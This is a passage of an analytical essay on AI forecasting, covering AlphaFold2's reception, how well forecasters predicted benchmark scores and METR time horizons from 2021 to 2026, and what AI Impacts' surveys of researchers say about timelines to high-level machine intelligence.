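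Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 530,495 proteins and measured how much of each one AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. They estimate that, for a protein predicted with high confidence over its full length, the release raised structure deposits by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive by 64%. The number of first structures did not increase, and those that appeared tended to be close to known ones. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in new positions or bound to other molecules, and fewer with novel folds.

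The 41% is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total because it compares well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, and researchers may have shifted effort between them. The disagreement about new proteins is harder to resolve. Sun and colleagues measure a share against a falling trend, so they count it as a gain if the share stops falling. Mohnen and Gans look for a rise in first structures and find none. Hill and Stein also cite Qian (2026), who found that biologists were moving away from the best-predicted proteins. Biologists clearly took up AlphaFold2, but estimates of its effect on their choice of targets depend heavily on how researchers measure novelty.

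### Did the blind test make people accept the result faster?

Most people at the 2020 conference seem to have agreed within days that the problem was solved for single proteins, whereas people argued for years about what Deep Blue had shown. CASP is an obvious explanation for the quick agreement. AlQuraishi wrote in 2018 that DeepMind's results would have been much less convincing outside CASP. In 2020 people unfamiliar with the contest suggested that AlphaFold2 had merely fitted known structures. AlQuraishi wondered whether that year's proteins had been easy, but the organisers had measured their difficulty and found them harder than those in the previous few contests.

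The assessors could also set extra tests. According to a passage from *Science* that Hasnain quotes on his blog, the organisers worried that DeepMind might be cheating. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, therefore gave DeepMind a protein whose structure his team had failed to find in ten years. AlphaFold2's prediction let the team make sense of its data.

AlQuraishi noticed that structure predictors agreed most readily about the result, although it threatened their careers, and that reactions were more mixed in more distant fields. This fits the idea that people who trust a test accept its results sooner. But his evidence came mostly from Twitter, and the predictors also knew more about the problem, which may explain their agreement instead.

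Chess also had a clear public test, so the comparison with it is weaker than it looks. Critics of Deep Blue mostly accepted that it had won, but disagreed about whether winning showed intelligence. Similarly, CASP quickly established how accurate the predictions were, but people went on arguing about what "solved" should mean, which the test could not settle. Go is another difficulty for the hypothesis, because professionals came to accept AlphaGo's strength and changed their play without any blind assessment.

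Usefulness is a strong rival explanation. A biologist who wanted a structure could use AlphaFold2's answer whatever she thought about machine intelligence. Before the 2020 conference, predictions from the contest had already helped laboratories solve three difficult crystal structures. After July 2021, anyone could check the program against their own unpublished data. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) found in *AI-qualizing Science* that AlphaFold also helped researchers at lower-ranked universities publish in top journals.

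People may also have accepted the result more easily because few of them had ever thought that predicting a protein's shape was part of what made humans special. The result did threaten specialists' standing, and that threat had affected how they reacted in 2018. AlQuraishi describes how many of them first feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them, then felt relieved that its ideas were familiar, and then slightly belittled its success by crediting it to Google's money. The 2018 result came from the same blind contest, so blind assessment alone does not prevent rationalization. By 2020 DeepMind's lead was so large that its success was much harder to belittle.

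One case on each side is too few to separate these causes. A better comparison would measure how quickly specialists accepted AI results of similar size and usefulness, some from blind contests and some announced by the companies that produced them. On the present evidence, the contest probably saved biologists months of argument about whether the predictions were accurate, while usefulness better explains why they adopted them.

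## Benchmark forecasts, 2021 to 2026: did forecasters learn from their misses?

AlQuraishi did not write down a probability for AlphaFold's score, but since 2021 hundreds of people have recorded forecasts for other AI tests. Most concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. New scores appear every few months, so anyone can check whether forecasters who missed in one round did better in the next.

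### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best AI score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH contains problems from contests for strong secondary-school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The other two benchmarks tested whether programs could recognise actions in videos and classify pictures altered to fool them.

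The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasting contest began. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the best system scored 68%. They had thought both results extremely unlikely. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, while recognition of altered pictures improved somewhat more slowly than they expected.

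Google published the MATH result on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. Judging a forecast on a single date can therefore exaggerate a miss. But the forecasters had not expected MATH to pass 50% until 2025, so the result still came about three years early.

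Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a bad job. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may have hurt them on MMLU but probably mattered less on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had posted his own predictions, thought the MATH result would very likely have fallen in the top 5% of his forecast even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026 with no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3%, even four years later. In 2021, Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress on MATH than Hypermind's forecasters did, though he assumed they were right.

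He then published his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) shows that he did much better. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. His reasoning also held up fairly well. Most of the improvements he had listed for MATH happened, though he forgot that larger models would also train on more data.

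Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but they corrected only one of their two large errors. The MATH score fell within their range, while the MMLU score was again far above it. Steinhardt had warned publicly that their median of 72.5% for MMLU looked too low, because combining two published methods should already give about 74%. One commenter wondered whether some people had never updated their old predictions, which would mean the cause was inattention rather than a refusal to learn.

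### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts and then tried to persuade each other. At first the superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that a MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts after Google's surprising result, and at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress.

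The final forecasts were still low. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

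The experts gave olympiad gold an 8.6% chance, almost the same as Christiano's 8%. Their lead over the superforecasters on AI did not extend to other subjects, and the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Experts also expected more than superforecasters did from climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because people who work on a technology tend to expect more from it.

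Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Those rules did well because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, a forecast of no change would have been far off.

### Why steady progress looks abrupt

Part of the difficulty is that a percentage is a misleading scale for measuring progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that a system answers a question correctly is

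chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. The logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, or log-odds, is a(θ − b). If ability rises by the same amount every month, the odds grow by the same factor every month. A whole benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, so its score follows this pattern only roughly.

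Suppose a benchmark score starts at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49, and the odds double every three months:

| Quarter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 91% | 95% |

A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first three scores would expect about 21% in quarter 7. The actual score would be 72%, even though underlying progress had not sped up. Later, she might see the score rise only from 91% to 95% and wrongly conclude that progress was stalling.

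This does not explain the miss on MATH. Hypermind's forecasters expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% in one year and to just over 50% in four, which means the odds of a correct answer would double about once a year. The shape of that curve was sensible, but it rose too slowly. The odds actually doubled nearly four times in the first year and a little more than once in the second, so the June 2022 result was a real jump, even in log-odds.

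### The 2025 survey

In late 2024 a website called AI Digest invited people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 did. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
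| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The misses on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified were about the same size when measured by the change in the odds, though one looks much larger in percentage points, and only the miss on Cybench stands out. Some respondents had ignored the trend on Cybench and argued that the tasks were hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Forecasters aimed too high on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that companies were training hard for the test and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and could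 not fully explain why the score stopped at 81%.

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, and the organisers later added this figure to the survey. Many respondents therefore had to predict a rise to 41% from 24% rather than from 2%. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third, had entered her answers a week before the announcement. She reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that FrontierMath was about the only benchmark on which her forecast was not too high.

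Almost everyone underestimated revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for some 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue multiplied by about 4.8 in a single year.

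Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They still underestimated revenue, which is striking because people with such views might be expected to exaggerate progress. Their good record on benchmarks does not show that forecasters had learned from 2022, because the respondents were different people from those in the tournament and had to look only one year ahead instead of two or three.

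Survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. In the tournament, there was likewise no link between accuracy on near-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores a year ahead are therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the next twenty years.

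### Forecasting the length of a task

Benchmarks stop being informative when models approach 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by researchers at the testing organisation METR, proposed a measure without a fixed ceiling. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the time people need increases. The 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. The paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

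A time horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster. An AI with that horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are tidier than most real work and that the human times are those of a newcomer to the project. Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR (2026) puts them 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on sight than for software.

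The measure is also noisy. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range of one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks in the new set, so METR estimated how long the others would take people. It estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. The choice of tasks also affects the apparent speed of progress. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one.

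Members of the LEAP panel forecast the best 80% horizon in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey began. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

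That single result could be too high, given the noise. But the forecasts were also low compared with the trends METR had already published, which would have given these horizons by the end of 2026:

| Trend | Doubling time | 80% horizon at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

METR calculated these doubling times for the 50% horizon, but found that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. The typical panel member expected slightly slower progress than the slowest of the three doubling times implies. The forecasts for a horizon of eight hours are harder to defend. The median expert expected it by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Starting from the May result, the horizon would reach eight hours around the end of January 2027 even if it doubled only every 196 days. Panel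 members may have expected METR to run out of tasks long enough to measure such a horizon. That would be a reasonable worry, since METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

Cotra made a similar error at the start of 2026. On 14 January she predicted that the best 50% horizon would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Doubling every 196 days would have brought it to about 18 hours, while doubling every 109 days, the pace since 2024 on the older task set, would have brought it to about 51 hours. She knew that progress might have sped up, but her forecast was only a little above the slower trend. In February METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra raised her forecast for December to more than 100 hours.

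Cotra made this large revision after one uncertain measurement, but she also had other evidence. The model had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and agents had completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks. The new forecast also assumes that the fast trend will continue, because at the slower rate of one doubling every 196 days, 12 hours would grow to only about 35 hours by December. METR may be unable to tell whether she was right, because its tasks are too short.

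### Todd's review of his own errors

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most people's forecasts, but models passed that in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he had predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models had already reached 53% a year before that date.

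He blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older trend, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two. He also had not realized that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. He says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

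Choosing a figure halfway between two trends can be reasonable. A forecaster who thinks both trends are equally likely will guess too low if the faster one continues and too high if it doesn't, so one low forecast does not show that she reasoned badly. She would do better to give a wide range, with substantial probability on both outcomes, and revise it quickly as results come in. Cotra gave only about a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours, so her range was probably too narrow as well as too low.

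It is also unclear how much of Todd's miss on FrontierMath came from misreading the scale. In log-odds, the rise from 2% in December 2024 to 41% a year later was about as large as the rise from 41% to 94% over the next nine months, which looks like a fairly steady pace. But o3 scored 24% later in December 2024, and measured from that score, the odds doubled only about once in 2025 and then more than four times by September 2026. Todd's August 2025 forecast may therefore have been a fair reading of a slow period. By January 2026, Cotra was predicting about 80% for the end of the year, which was still too low but much closer.

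Revenue forecasts improved, but the superforecasters' forecast was still too low. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd finds that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. This miss was proportionally much smaller than the one for 2025. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or the size of the economy.

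AI's progress in mathematical research surprised nearly everyone. Todd had given a 7% chance to AI solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027, and he now counts OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, as having done so. He had expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly, and AI to lag further behind on research that needs new ideas than on hard problems with known answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on LEAP gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

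The mathematics results led at least one forecaster to revise a related belief. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, partly because they did not seem to produce new insights. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew that reason because models now solve important open problems, and he judged them close to the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in the conclusion. But he also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

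### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. The best documented is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then AI research within about two years. Two of its creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best real score was 74.5%. It also predicted that a leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that value only in October. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

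By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The rise came partly from a change in scoring, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, on which the scenario had done badly. Other predictions still looked too fast. China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had supposed. The scenario's creators now think this second gap is mainly because they overestimated the speed-up at the start.

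*AI 2027* described the course its creators thought most likely, but each of them thought AI would more likely than not take longer. This explains how they could find that progress was slower than in the scenario and still move their own dates for the automation of coding earlier, as the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports.

In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed 69 questions from a tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Across all the questions, they showed no sign of bias. Prieto doubts that all the measures are very informative about AI. One, for example, was the power of the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

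Prominent people have made much bolder predictions. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes David Patterson as seeing "zero chance" that AGI would not arrive by the end of the following year, and he defined AGI as AI capable of doing all jobs. In August 2026 Cotra judged that AI agents were still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. The same collection includes Julian Schrittwieser's prediction that models would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. He was right if a 50% success rate is enough, since METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but at an 80% success rate the best result in May was about three hours.

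### How many separate misses were there?

The long list of low forecasts exaggerates how often forecasters were wrong, because the errors were not independent. In the persuasion tournament, experts gave between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters to each of the four outcomes in the table. If the outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, and anyone who was wrong about that would probably miss all four. The evidence that experts understood AI better is therefore much closer to 2 or 4 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

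The same is true of benchmarks in any one year, since a model that does well on one usually does well on others, so it makes more sense to count periods. Forecasters were far too low for 2022. For June 2023, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were about right, but Hypermind's forecasters were not. The 2024 volunteers were about right on most benchmarks for 2025, and most forecasts for 2026 were again too low. Cotra was too high on most benchmarks for 2025 and too low for 2026. This pattern looks more like a habit of expecting the recent pace to continue, which fails when the pace changes, than like a fixed bias, though four periods are too few to be sure.

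The choice of questions also makes forecasters more likely to underestimate progress. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so a score may start at 2%, where it can rise a lot but barely fall. They also need tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for companies to train models on. When Cotra checked ten predictions about 2026 in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics but only roughly on schedule in organising events and making videos. She warned that she had picked milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI.

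People also choose which old forecasts to revisit. Todd praises Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, for predicting in July 2025 that AI would soon do outstanding mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but many prominent people made bold claims that year, and some were bound to come true. To judge his forecasting, we would also need to know how many of his other predictions failed.

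## AI researchers' timelines, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It sends the same questions to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences, whether or not they have thought much about the field's long-term future. Because the project surveys the whole field and publishes every answer, nobody can pick out only the lucky forecasts afterwards.

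The survey had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022, all from two conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded it to six conferences and journals and invited around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778, or 15%, replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" so that people worried about AI would not be especially likely to take part. Nearly all the questions stay the same between rounds, but most of the respondents are new, so the survey is a repeated cross-section.

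### From three answers to one curve

The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo human workers at every task, will be feasible. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers to get a probability for every year, then average the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, so it can differ a good deal from the middle respondent's answer.

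A second question is about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 2016 figure for this question comes from *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), by the writer Scott Alexander.

| Survey | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labour | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
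| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Some pages give 2059 as the HLMI date from the 2022 survey. Grace (2022) published that figure in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* soon after the survey closed. Her team later changed its code slightly and cleaned the data more thoroughly, which moved the date to 2060.

AI Impacts surveyed another 1,580 researchers in 2024 but did not publish the results until 2026. Expectations seem to have moved earlier again, judging by the headline, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The respondents answered before an AI had won gold at the math olympiad, so their answers were already old when they were published.

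### Was 13 years too much?

Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, but forecast dates slip later when nothing happens. If researchers had still thought HLMI was 45 years away, their 2022 date would have been 2067, so their forecast had moved about seven years sooner by that measure. This figure is rough, because someone who had seen almost no chance of HLMI before 2022 would have learned little from its absence and had less reason to push the date back.

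The date then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. This was a fairly small change in probability. In 2022 the average curve gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. The 2023 curve gave 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), so it must have given about 60% by 2060. Moving from 50% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is smaller than the ratio of 2 that Christiano had planned to use for a single olympiad gold medal.

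The researchers' unchanged forecasts before 2022 are harder to defend. A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of HLMI and starts at 50% by 2061 should drop to about 45% after six years without it. The researchers stayed at about 50%, as if everything they had seen in those years favored HLMI by 2061 with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Those years included AlphaFold2 and GPT-3, the 2020 language model that first showed how much a larger program trained on more text could do. This evidence seems unlikely to have been weaker than that of the following fourteen months, so the researchers had probably underreacted before 2022 and were catching up afterward. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Alexander quotes, offers a possible explanation. He says people often change their forecasts because a striking event has prompted them to think through the arguments again.

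The revisions of 2023 were similar in proportion, though they differed widely in years. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%, and the wait for full automation fell from 142 years to 93, or by 35%. The survey also covers 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, which respondents in 2022 typically expected in about five years. Cutting that wait by the same proportion would make the forecast date about ten months earlier, after allowing for the year between surveys, and the actual average was one year. The forecast dates therefore moved by roughly what one would expect (48 years for full automation, 13 for HLMI and one for the narrower milestones) if respondents had decided that AI was moving about one and a half times as fast as they had thought.

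### New people or changed minds?

A sample with more people who expect fast progress could produce the same pattern, and the 2023 sample was nearly four times as large and came from more places. Grace and colleagues found that adding conferences had no notable effect on opinion. The largest regional difference they report also looks too small to explain the 13-year shift. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so even replacing every other respondent with someone educated in Asia would have moved the date by at most 11 years.

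Turnover among respondents matters more over the whole period from 2016. In 2023, half the respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less. Many of them could not have answered the first survey, so comparing 2016 with 2023 partly means comparing two generations of researchers.

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in late 2019. Respondents as a whole put a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2060, much like the respondents of 2016. The team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. This group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, and forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier. The safest reading is that these researchers did not expect HLMI any sooner in 2019 than they had in 2016.

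That is still evidence against the idea that the flat average hid a large group of people who were quickly becoming convinced, but it cannot show whose views changed in 2023. Alexander notes that 45 of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, but a sample that small would give only a very rough estimate.

### Sooner, but no more dangerous

Researchers did not become more pessimistic as their timelines shortened. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Respondents' answers about an intelligence explosion, in which AI does most research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster, had hardly changed since 2016.

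This is consistent, since both questions ask what will happen once HLMI exists, and someone can revise the date without revising what follows. It is still a little odd, because about 70% of respondents in 2023 thought society should give more priority to AI safety research. If people think this research is needed and now believe there are 14 fewer years to do it, one might expect them to think the danger had grown.

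### Two questions that should have one answer

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for HLMI is 69 years earlier than the date for full automation of labour. The two dates should be close, since machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the HLMI date moved one year earlier, while the full automation date moved 26 years later.

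Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before the question about full automation, respondents estimate when machines will replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science will continue without serious disruption. Some respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions in both questions not to. A RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which was mostly drafted by language models, makes this mistake when it describes full automation as requiring economic deployment.

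The form of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to become 50% likely, and the median answer was 20. It asked others how likely HLMI was within a given number of years, and the median answer was 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the gap probably comes from the form of the question rather than from differences between the groups.

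Among respondents who gave years, the survey's combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 29 years in 2022 to 17 in 2023. Among those who gave probabilities, it fell from 46 years to 34. Both forecasts fell by 12 years, so the wording of the question does not explain the change. But the two wordings produced forecasts 17 years apart in both years, a larger difference than the 12-year drop that made the news. The survey is therefore a better guide to changes in opinion than to the date of HLMI.

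Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers to see how much the headline result depends on the method of combining them. He weighted the two questions equally and, for each year, used the median probability instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better, but the mean can describe a view that hardly anyone holds. For full automation by 2080, many respondents gave probabilities close to 0% and many others close to 100%.

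He also checked which of the survey's two dates other articles repeated. Of 20 articles that cited the survey, seven gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only 2047, the HLMI date, when experts expected machines to surpass people. The seventh also gave 2116, the date for full automation.

Adamczewski would prefer a single combined estimate, partly to stop readers from choosing whichever date suits them. He also advises reporting a range, which is easier to accept. When people give very different answers to two versions of a question, averaging the answers does not reveal what they really think. The researchers may never have had a settled view, and many had little reason to form one, since they work on problems such as computer vision or robot arms.

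### How the milestone forecasts turned out

HLMI has not arrived, but many of the 32 milestones have. Alexander checked them in June 2023 and found that the 2016 respondents had done remarkably well. By his count, they had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. They had expected AI to write a good secondary-school history essay in 2023, and it did. The only result outside their 90% range was for the video game Angry Birds. They had been almost sure AI would beat the best human players by then, but it had not.

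The 2022 survey's forecasts were much less accurate. AI had already reached nine milestones, all earlier than respondents expected, and eight were outside the 90% range. AI had reached some of them before the survey began. The program Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet in 2022 the median forecast for winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

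Nine early results and no late ones is less damning than it sounds. None of the 2022 median dates fell before 2024, so a milestone that AI reached by June 2023 was bound to count as early, and a forecast that was too optimistic could not yet have failed. The results outside the 90% range are better evidence. But if respondents gave each of 32 milestones a chance of just under 10% of coming so soon, about three should have done so anyway. Five of the surprises also came from a single program, so they are closer to one miss than to five. (Alexander's tallies are approximate in any case, because he counts two milestones, on video and speech, as reached in one table and not in the other.)

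The errors about milestones AI had already reached are harder to excuse. Alexander doesn't think respondents were simply confused to find such questions in a survey about the future, because they predicted similar waits for milestones that ChatGPT was about to reach. They were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

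He suggests that people answer with a length of time that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. Someone who says "six years" to mean "hard, but not impossible" will look wise if the thing happens six years later, but foolish if another pollster asks just before it happens and gets the same answer. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates slipped by a median of three years. They would all have slipped by six years if respondents had only ever answered this way, and not at all if respondents had stuck to their original dates.

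Some forecasts moved a long way in the right direction. In 2016 researchers expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in 2051. In 2022 they expected it in 2027. An AI won olympiad gold in 2025, so the second forecast was much closer. Cutting the wait from 35 years to five also suggests that researchers weren't just repeating a comfortable number. The 2016 survey probably owed more to luck than it seemed to, and the 2022 survey was probably somewhat less bad than it looked. Neither gives much reason to trust the researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

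### Does the date keep receding?

People have long complained that AI forecasts always put general intelligence 15 to 25 years away. Alexander gives a version called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, that puts it 30 years away. A 30-year forecast is near enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check it.

If the complaint were true, surveys would report the same wait no matter when they were taken. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives an earlier figure from a survey whose results first appeared in 2014.

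| Survey | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2014 | 2040–2050 | 26–36 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
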